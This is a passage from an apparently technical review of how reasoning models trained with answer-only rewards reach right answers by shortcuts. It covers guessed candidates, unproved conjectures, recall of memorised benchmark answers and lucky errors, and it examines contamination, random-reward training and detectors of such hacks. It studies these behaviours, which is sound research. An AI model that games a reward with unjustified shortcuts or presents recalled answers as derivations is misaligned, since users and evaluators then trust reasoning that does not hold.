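The share of right answers that the detector flagged comes closest to measuring unearned reward. On the two harder tiers, it ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers included as a weak reference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was next highest at 28.8%, while GPT-5.5 had 21.0% and Kimi K3 had 11.0%.

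The detector caught only 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed more hacks than it raised false alarms. That is plausible for the whole collection, but it need not hold for a model that seldom takes shortcuts, because most of its solutions are clean and could be wrongly flagged. If the two error rates were constant, the detector would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The error rates evidently vary, though, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions.

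### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested four instructions meant to discourage shortcuts. The strictest requires the model to name its method before it starts and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step is a guess, the model must state that it cannot solve the problem rigorously.

The paper's introduction reports that this instruction cut accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. Sound accuracy, the share of problems with a right answer and no detected hack, fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. In the paper's detailed results for mathematics, accuracy instead fell from 52.8% to 44.0% and sound accuracy from 41.8% to 40.6%. Accuracy fell further than sound accuracy in both sets of figures, so much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. The drop in sound accuracy was six percentage points in the introduction but about one in the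 detailed results.

A milder instruction worked better. The researchers told the model that it would earn credit only for reasoning from which the answer must follow, but allowed exhaustive enumeration where that was the intended method. In mathematics, the share of hacks fell from 32.4% to 16.9%, while accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 51.5% and sound accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.6%. Models could evidently derive some of the answers they had been reaching by shortcuts. However, some of the improvement may be cosmetic. The researchers based the instructions and the detector on the same expert labels, so a model that follows the instruction may only be writing in a way the detector accepts.

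Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with answer-only rewards encourages these shortcuts, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. They present this as a conjecture and did not train a model to test it. Their comparison of successive models does not clearly support it. The share of hacks fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so these trends cannot isolate the effect of the reward. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards and count the shortcuts in each.

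### When search is legitimate mathematics

Trying cases is often a good method. Listing the divisors of 24 solves the perfect-power problem, and many proofs work through a finite number of cases. Ren and colleagues agree, so they judge a technique by its role in the solution. Testing candidates is legitimate if it is an accepted method for the problem and the search covers every possibility. It is a hack if the model recalls one candidate, checks it against a condition that other candidates might also meet, and never rules those out. A model may also cite an established theorem, but it may not call a formula "known" at the step where it should derive it.

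One of the paper's examples shows how hard this boundary is to apply. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this search as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory and verifies only that the product matches. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right.

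This may be a fair complaint for a benchmark that tests number theory, but a training reward that penalised the solution would discourage a correct and efficient method. The model's answer to the sequence problem, however, was unjustified by any standard.

Checking each step for errors does not reliably separate hacks from clean solutions either. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with right answers, it passed 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions for small slips. A search can do every calculation correctly and still stop before ruling out the alternatives.

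### Filters on guessable problems

Developers can also keep problems with guessable answers out of the training set. Guo and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the systems whose developers discard multiple-choice questions or convert them to an open format. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions for its own reasoning model to rule out guessing.

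A question that begins "Which of the following" may make no sense without its options, and a language model that rewrites it may change its meaning. Guo and colleagues got better results by replacing the weak options than by removing all the options. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.6% across five tests after training on medical questions with improved options, and 40.8% after training on questions with the options removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 51.9% and 50.5%. However, four of the five tests were themselves multiple-choice, and on the fifth, Llama did slightly better after training without options.

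ByteDance also altered some mathematics problems so that their answers would be whole numbers, which are easier to check but may also be easier to find by searching. Ren and colleagues found hacks in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark whose answers are formulas. They suspect that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, although the two benchmarks also differ in subject.

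A filter can instead test each problem separately. The developer asks a model several times for the answer alone, with no reasoning, and removes the problem if any attempt is right. With eight attempts, this would remove 90% of the four-option questions on which the model can only guess, but only 0.8% of problems whose answers range from 0 to 999. It would also remove many problems with remembered answers, because it works like the direct-answer probe that Mang and colleagues used to look for memorisation. But it also discards problems that the model can solve without writing out any reasoning.

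Such a filter may not work for another model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined 400 legal multiple-choice questions that had passed a filter for guessability. Shown the options without the question, GPT-5.6 chose the right one 52.4% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, about chance. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a problem that passes the filter at the start may become guessable later.

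Benchmark designers have tried to choose answers that are hard to guess. For BeyondAIME, a set of 100 competition-style problems, ByteDance used whole-number answers with no fixed range and avoided trivial values such as numbers that appear in the problem. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, uses numbers or other objects that SymPy can represent as answers, and its designers meant them to be guessproof.

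Even so, a model can reach a FrontierMath answer without a full argument. Epoch AI had fourteen mathematicians review 29 responses by o3-mini-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Thirteen of the responses had the right answer, and in a substantial minority of those the model skipped part of the intended reasoning by guessing. In one, it calculated the answer from a correct conjecture that it did not try to prove. A large answer space does not prevent this, because the model derives its answer from an unproved claim that happens to be true.

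In some research problems, the goal is to find a mathematical object with certain properties, and a program can test whether a submitted object has them. Passing the test proves the answer correct, so a model that finds such an object by search has solved the problem and needs no further justification. But according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, often only one side of a question in its collection of open problems can be checked this way. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it cannot verify a claim that no such object exists.

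## Training with random or wrong rewards as evidence of contamination

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each response 1 or 0 with equal probability regardless of its answer. After 300 training steps, the model's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

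A reward is spurious if it carries no information, or wrong information, about whether the answer is right. The researchers compared several spurious and weak rewards with the correct reward. They used the same training set for every reward except the wrong-answer reward, for which they kept only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
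|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them could still reinforce mostly sound work. The random reward is harder to explain. If six of eight rollouts are right, most of the rewarded ones will be right, but so will most of the penalised ones. Averaged over many coin tosses, every rollout has an advantage of zero, whether it is right or wrong.

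Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 contest, which is newer than the model, all rewards except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Contamination was an obvious possible explanation for this pattern, since training on noise might make memorised answers easier to retrieve. If so, a gain from random rewards would be a sign of contaminated data, and researchers could use such training to test for it.

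### Fresh arithmetic as a clean test

Wu and colleagues, whose partial-prompt test had found that Qwen models knew much of MATH-500 by heart, needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is to evaluate

45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

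The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model almost never hits such a number exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it hardly anything to learn from. The researchers instead used a graded reward for an answer a when the right answer is b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

(They add a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Here an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8587 earns 0.50 and 8000 earns 0.47.

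Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With the graded reward, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts. With random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, training was unstable and produced at most a small gain on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which gave credit for being wrong, quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

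The RandomCalculation experiment shows that random rewards don't help this model with every kind of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the gains on MATH-500, because the training problems, the test problems and the form of the correct reward all changed together. Long arithmetic is also a poor substitute for competition problems. A competition problem usually allows several methods, so a model can score higher just by choosing its best method more often. An arithmetic expression leaves little choice of method, and a single slip can make the answer wrong. If random rewards work by making the model use a good method more often, they would fail on RandomCalculation even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

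The two AIME contests are a fairer comparison and support the contamination account, although each has only 30 problems. Yan and colleagues also report that training with spurious rewards slightly improved results on LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the model. The gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to format its solutions better or to use abilities it already had.

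Wu and colleagues also compared what the model wrote before and after training. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of one text reappears in the same order in another.

| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Wrong answer | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's responses changed much less on MATH-500, which the researchers took as a sign that it was retrieving memorised text. But the difference between the benchmarks is about as large with correct rewards as with random ones, so it may be due to the type of problem. Solutions to long arithmetic problems are mostly intermediate decimals, which change whenever the model rounds differently or reorders the steps. Running the same comparison on the 2025 AIME would show whether the model's responses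 to unfamiliar competition problems are as stable as its responses to MATH-500.

### A starting score that understated the model

A large gain can also come from a starting score that is too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template than without it. The base model had not trained on text in that format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned the model to the score it could already reach without the template.

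*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the same model's performance by 19.4 points without training. This was nearly as much as the gain from random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated.

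The choice of answer-reading program can also create a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored the outputs of four pairs of released models twice. Each pair was a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on correct rewards. Answer-reading programs from public code, some of which read only boxed answers, gave an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. A program that also accepts a plain "The correct answer is B" gave a gain of 4.0 points. The difference, 82% of the reported gain, came from where the models wrote their answers.

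This doesn't directly explain the MATH-500 result, because Lyu found almost no such effect there with programs that read the box. Both before and after training, 96% to 97% of outputs with a readable answer had a box. But that figure excludes responses with no readable answer, such as those where the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Training could still raise the score by making those less common.

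A low starting score explains how the model could improve without learning any mathematics, but it does not show whether the recovered ability is skill or memory. The chat template also sharply reduced the share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen could answer from their opening words, so removing the template, or training the model to perform well with it, may bring back memorised answers too.

### How clipping could strengthen existing habits

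Shao and colleagues proposed instead that the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, the share with code reached 95.6%.

To test whether the code mattered, the researchers made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose by 15.0 points. When they combined the format reward with a ban on Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But the wrong-answer reward still worked on MATH-500 with the same ban, so code can't be the whole explanation.

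Random rewards could favour a habit like this through the clipping term in GRPO. For each token in a rollout, let ρ be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Training maximises this quantity, averaged over tokens and rollouts:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

A is the rollout's advantage. If ρ falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the clip function replaces it with the nearer limit, and ε is usually 0.2. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Shao and colleagues set β to zero, which leaves only the first term.

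At the first update after a batch of rollouts, ρ is 1 for every token and clipping does nothing. Their set-up made eight updates per batch, so ρ could drift. Once ρ passes 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the probability, because the clipped value is constant and its gradient is zero. A negative advantage can still lower it. Below 0.8, a negative advantage has no effect, but a positive one can still raise the probability. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, except where clipping removes one of them.

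| Value of ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushes up | No effect | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushes up | Pushes down | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Pushes down | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls each probability back towards its old value, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping resists small drifts in either direction. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping corrects only this token's downward drifts. Over many batches, likely tokens should become still more likely, and so should habits such as starting a Python program.

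Wu and colleagues also use clipping to explain recall, since it amplifies high-probability continuations and a memorised answer is one of them. Shao and colleagues instead argue that clipping amplifies existing habits, such as writing code. They note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which suggests that it was not just repeating stored answers. Their account also fits the failures in other models. A version of OLMo2-7B trained on example responses wrote code 98% of the time but got only 21% of those responses right, compared with 40% of its responses in words, so strengthening its habit of writing code would not help.

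When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, in June 2025, but presented clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the training with similar settings and found that the upper limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

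The calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it appears. It compares typical sizes, but with random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, while the correction keeps pushing in the same direction. Over thousands of updates, a small consistent bias can outweigh larger random changes. The runs without clipping are better evidence, because if a model can gain from random rewards without clipping, clipping isn't necessary for the effect.

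Clipping may still change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards it lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over different responses. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to the upper clipping limit and reports that the lower limit raises entropy. But lower entropy does not guarantee better answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder problems from past AIME contests, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

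They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. In a group of G rollouts with c right answers, they define the damage as the total advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers, minus what random rewards give them. Its average is c(G − c)/G. With 16 rollouts, this is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if either fourteen or two are right, so low damage doesn't imply a strong model. Random rewards give the right answers zero advantage on average, so the formula only measures the missing learning signal. It may explain why training is steadier for a model that is nearly always right, but not why the model improves.

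Their experiments do show the effect outside Qwen2.5-Math. Without clipping, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards, but then training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The researchers treat this as evidence against the contamination explanation, but they also write that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

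### Gains on newly generated problems

A gain on problems generated after the model's training would be stronger evidence that contamination is not the only cause. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains in OLMo-2-7B. They generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and trained saved copies of the model from different stages of its development.

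Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next copy, taken shortly after mid-training began, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points. Mid-training uses more carefully selected and task-focused data.

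Results varied widely around the average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across the twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10. The best run is a misleading measure because picking it requires the right answers.

Mao and colleagues argue that what a model can attain with further training, which they call its reachability, depends on more than the quality of the responses it trains on. In one experiment, they trained the copies from just before and just after the start of mid-training on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier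 one 0.6. The number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward was the same for both copies, so it can't explain the difference between them.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and to put the answer on a marked final line, one copy's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

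Recall of the training answers cannot explain this, because the random questions had no answers. The model may have learned to follow the instruction more reliably, including the part about the final line. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism could be superficial. Rescoring the saved outputs, as Lyu did, would show how much of the gain came from answers already present in another form.

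These results show that random rewards can help even when a model hasn't memorised the test answers. The gains on MATH-500 may still have had a different cause, since Qwen had memorised many of those problems, while the OLMo model was solving new ones. Mid-training may also have made OLMo familiar with this type of word problem.

### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the original model with versions trained on spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in a text. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

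The researchers tracked perplexity during 150 steps of training with wrong-answer rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the right answers but rose for the full text, meaning that it became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the problems around them. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. The researchers took the MATH-500 result as a sign that training had led Qwen to recall stored answers directly from the problems. That is plausible, but LiveMathBench is also much harder for Qwen, which solved only 21% of it after training. Its perplexity there may have stayed high partly because it couldn't work out the answers, not only because it hadn't memorised them.

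Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answers returned, to find where in the network the change acts. Copying worked well up to layer 20 but failed abruptly at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to the signal. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge, restored more answers than copying the attention blocks, which move information between tokens.

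They then restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on a set of MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy on problems the model had solved both before and after training was almost unchanged.

However, the researchers classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition selects any problem on which the model improved, including some it may have solved by switching to Python or finishing its answer properly. The selected problems are also likely to be borderline ones, on which almost any disturbance would lower the score. In the test that restored the layers, the original model already solved 78% of the leaked set, which seems inconsistent with the definition unless the two evaluations differed in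 their settings or by chance.

Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in every version of the layer test, which suggests that not every borderline problem would react in the same way. The test set was probably small, though, given how few LiveMathBench problems the trained model solved.

The researchers also changed the activity of selected neurons while the model was answering. In layer 18, suppressing ten of them lowered accuracy on the contaminated data by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on clean data. This is the most direct evidence that particular parts of the network influence the result, but the selection method weakens it. It favoured neurons linked to the words of the right answer, so amplifying them may have given the model a hint.

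A more selective version intervened only when a classifier flagged a problem as likely to involve recall. It intervened on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 problems and removed 19 correct answers. It never intervened on the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench.

Together, the experiments make it credible that recall explains part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, but they do not measure how much. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model showed a similar pattern on a leaked set of only 38 problems. Yan and colleagues limit their claim to Qwen2.5 models with clear signs of leakage.

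### Random rewards as a negative control

The developers of Olmo 3 trained their model with random rewards as a negative control, a run that should show no improvement if the set-up is sound. The model's benchmark scores did not rise, and the developers took this as evidence that the evaluation problems had not contaminated the training data.

Training with random rewards is a useful check on the training set-up. If random rewards bring no gain and correct rewards do, the gain from correct rewards probably isn't just a side effect of clipping, a change of format or a starting score that was too low. A researcher who reports only the run with correct rewards cannot rule out these explanations.

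Training with random or wrong rewards gives much weaker evidence of clean data than of contamination, because a contaminated model may fail to improve. Chen and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as potentially contaminated, but they found no gain comparable to the larger model's. A model that already recalls the answers reliably has little room to improve, and one that rarely recalls them may have no strong tendency for random rewards to amplify.

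The result of a run also depends on chance. If a contaminated model gains in half of its runs, as the most responsive OLMo-2 copy did on new problems, one run will miss the contamination 50% of the time, and three runs will all miss it 12.5% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that random rewards fail to help 90% of clean models and 50% of contaminated ones. Someone who initially thought a model equally likely to be clean or contaminated should be about 64% confident that it is clean after one run without a gain.

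A gain would not prove contamination either. Mao and colleagues report large gains from random rewards in OLMo-3-7B itself, using checkpoints from late in mid-training and newly generated arithmetic problems. This does not contradict the developers' result, since the developers used different problems and a different stage of training. But it shows that the model's response to random rewards depends on more than whether it has seen the test.

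The random-reward control also provides little evidence about recall during training. A model can earn rewards by recalling answers to the training problems even when the benchmarks are clean, and flat test scores under random rewards would not reveal this.

A positive control would make the result easier to interpret. The developers could train a copy of the model on known benchmark problems and then check whether random rewards raise its score. If the contaminated copy improved over several runs and the original did not, that would be good evidence that the original had no contamination of that kind and extent.

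## How common flawed reasoning is behind right answers, and what training does to it

To see how flawed reasoning leads to right answers, Mang and colleagues collected 680 responses from the version of Qwen3-4B-Base they had trained with answer-only rewards, four for each of 170 problems from MATH-500, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the responses with reference solutions and drafted a list of common failures. Four PhD students then checked the responses by hand and sorted the flawed positives into categories, writing an explanation when none fitted. They discarded five problems, one because it depended on a missing diagram and four because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence.

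| Category | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 on the next line |
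| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of x |

Some coincidences that lead flawed reasoning to a right answer are hard to spot. In one problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each of the three moves as a full application, so it undid the process only twice. The process sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and a second application sends it back, so undoing it twice gives the same point as undoing it six times.

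A response can also combine several flaws. When asked to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation, the model made two failed attempts and then stated the right pair without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1, and its argument that no other pair exists contained a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

### How the problems, the definition and the judge change the rate

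The annotators found flaws in 152 of the model's 403 right answers, or 38%. (The six categories add up to only 131, not 152.) Across this model and a second one that the researchers had trained with a reward for reasoning, the annotators found flaws in 14% of right answers on MATH-500, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

Ding and colleagues measured how often correct answers came with flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B attempt DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 training problems, and used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning. Between 20% and 40% of the rollouts with correct answers had flawed reasoning. The table compares this with other measurements, including one by Wen and colleagues on problems that a model had already learned to answer. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice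 science questions.

| Measured by | Model | Problems | Judge | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, after training | Four benchmarks | People | 38% |
| Mang and colleagues | The same responses | Four benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% |
| Ding and colleagues | Three models, before training | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, after training | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 15.5% |
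| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, after training | AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 10.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, after training | GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 45.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, after training | Training problems it nearly always answers correctly | An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | About 30% (median) |

These numbers measure different things. Ding and colleagues count a rollout as flawed if it has even one invalid step, and they suggest that a long rollout that depends on correcting its own mistakes could count too. Mang and colleagues told their judge to ignore mistakes that the model corrects. Wen and colleagues' judge also had to look for missing steps and incomplete justification. Ren and colleagues measured solution hacking, which is narrower than any of these because it requires a shortcut at an essential step.

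The definition matters because many of the flaws are minor. A reader could repair the division by x with one extra line, but no reasoning connects −827 to 73. Excluding neglected preconditions and errors that did not affect the answer leaves 82 of the 131 categorised flaws. If the same proportion holds for all 152 flawed responses, the rate falls from 38% to about 24%.

Automatic judges also make errors. In the study by Mang and colleagues, annotators disagreed with Gemini in 93 of the 388 cases (24%) where it marked a solution as flawed. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations and report a precision of 98.1%, but that figure measures how often Gemini was right when it marked a solution as sound.

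Ding and colleagues found the same tendency when they tested other models on labelled solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were actually flawed. Such models flagged trivial matters like unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-32B flagged 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of those it flagged were actually flawed. Its missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancel, since it would flag 100 solutions in a set containing about 94 flawed ones. If it was equally accurate on the training problems, the estimate of 20% to 40% is roughly right under that strict definition.

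People also checked 20 right answers per benchmark from the trained Qwen2.5-32B. They found flawed reasoning behind four on AIME 2024, one on AIME 2025 and ten on GPQA-Diamond. These samples are tiny, but they match the judge's finding that flawed reasoning is much more common behind right answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Stronger models on problems that invite shortcuts

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 selected problems to four leading models of 2025. Each model answered each problem once, and people judged the reasoning.

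| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

The researchers chose these problems for their flawed solutions, so the percentages are not general rates. They included a problem only if the small Qwen model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and every correct answer had flawed reasoning. The set therefore favours problems whose answers are easier to reach than to justify.

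One of the problems involves two rectangles whose corners D, E, C and F lie on one line. None of the models' solutions accounted for the different orders in which the four points could lie. Another problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. Claude found one pair by trial, reported that other values had failed, and concluded that there was only one.

The samples are also too small to rank the models reliably. GPT-5 gave four flawed answers out of 29, which is compatible with a true rate on such problems from about 6% to 31%. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate of flawed answers. The experiment shows that strong models still made these mistakes in 2025, but not how often they made them on ordinary problems.

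### Why answer-only rewards might favour valid reasoning

The proof that Wen and colleagues published in June 2025 explains how answer-only rewards can favour valid reasoning. For a given problem, let p be the share of rollouts with valid reasoning. Let α be the chance that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that invalid reasoning does. The theorem makes three assumptions:

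- Valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning, so α is greater than β.
- The group of rollouts is large enough for its average reward and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.
- The group contains both right and wrong answers.

The average reward in the group is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Valid rollouts earn α on average, and invalid ones earn β. Subtracting the group average gives

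valid: α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

invalid: β − μ = −p(α − β)

When α is greater than β, the first quantity is positive and the second is negative. GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation, which does not change their signs, so on average each update reinforces valid reasoning and discourages invalid reasoning. Wen and colleagues add that as valid reasoning spreads and lucky errors become rarer, the gap between α and β should widen and speed up the process. They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee better reasoning on new problems.

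They justify the first assumption by arguing that pretraining has given models a strong grasp of logic and facts. The assumption is very plausible for an unfamiliar problem with an open numerical answer, but it can fail when the model has memorised the answer. The table shows the average advantages when 30% of rollouts contain valid reasoning.

| Problem | α | β | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
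|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.99 | 0.05 | +1.40 | −0.60 |
| Half-remembered | 0.99 | 0.50 | +0.72 | −0.31 |
| Memorised | 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Memorised, and derivations often contain slips | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.36 | +0.15 |

In the last row the signs reverse, and training makes the model less likely to derive the answer. Whether this can happen depends partly on what counts as "valid". If any calculation slip makes a derivation invalid, α is close to 1 almost by definition, so recall can weaken the preference for valid reasoning but hardly reverse it. If a sound method with a small slip still counts as valid, recall can easily be more reliable than derivation. Real groups weaken the preference further because some contain only right answers and produce no update. In the third row, this would happen in about 73% of groups of eight rollouts.

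Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail and that training would then reinforce incorrect reasoning. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

The theorem has a second limitation that applies even when its assumptions hold. It compares valid reasoning with the average of all invalid reasoning, which includes both failed attempts and successful shortcuts. Suppose the rollouts for one problem divide as follows.

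| Rollouts | Share | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | 30% | 99% | +1.19 |
| Jump to a remembered answer | 10% | 95% | +1.11 |
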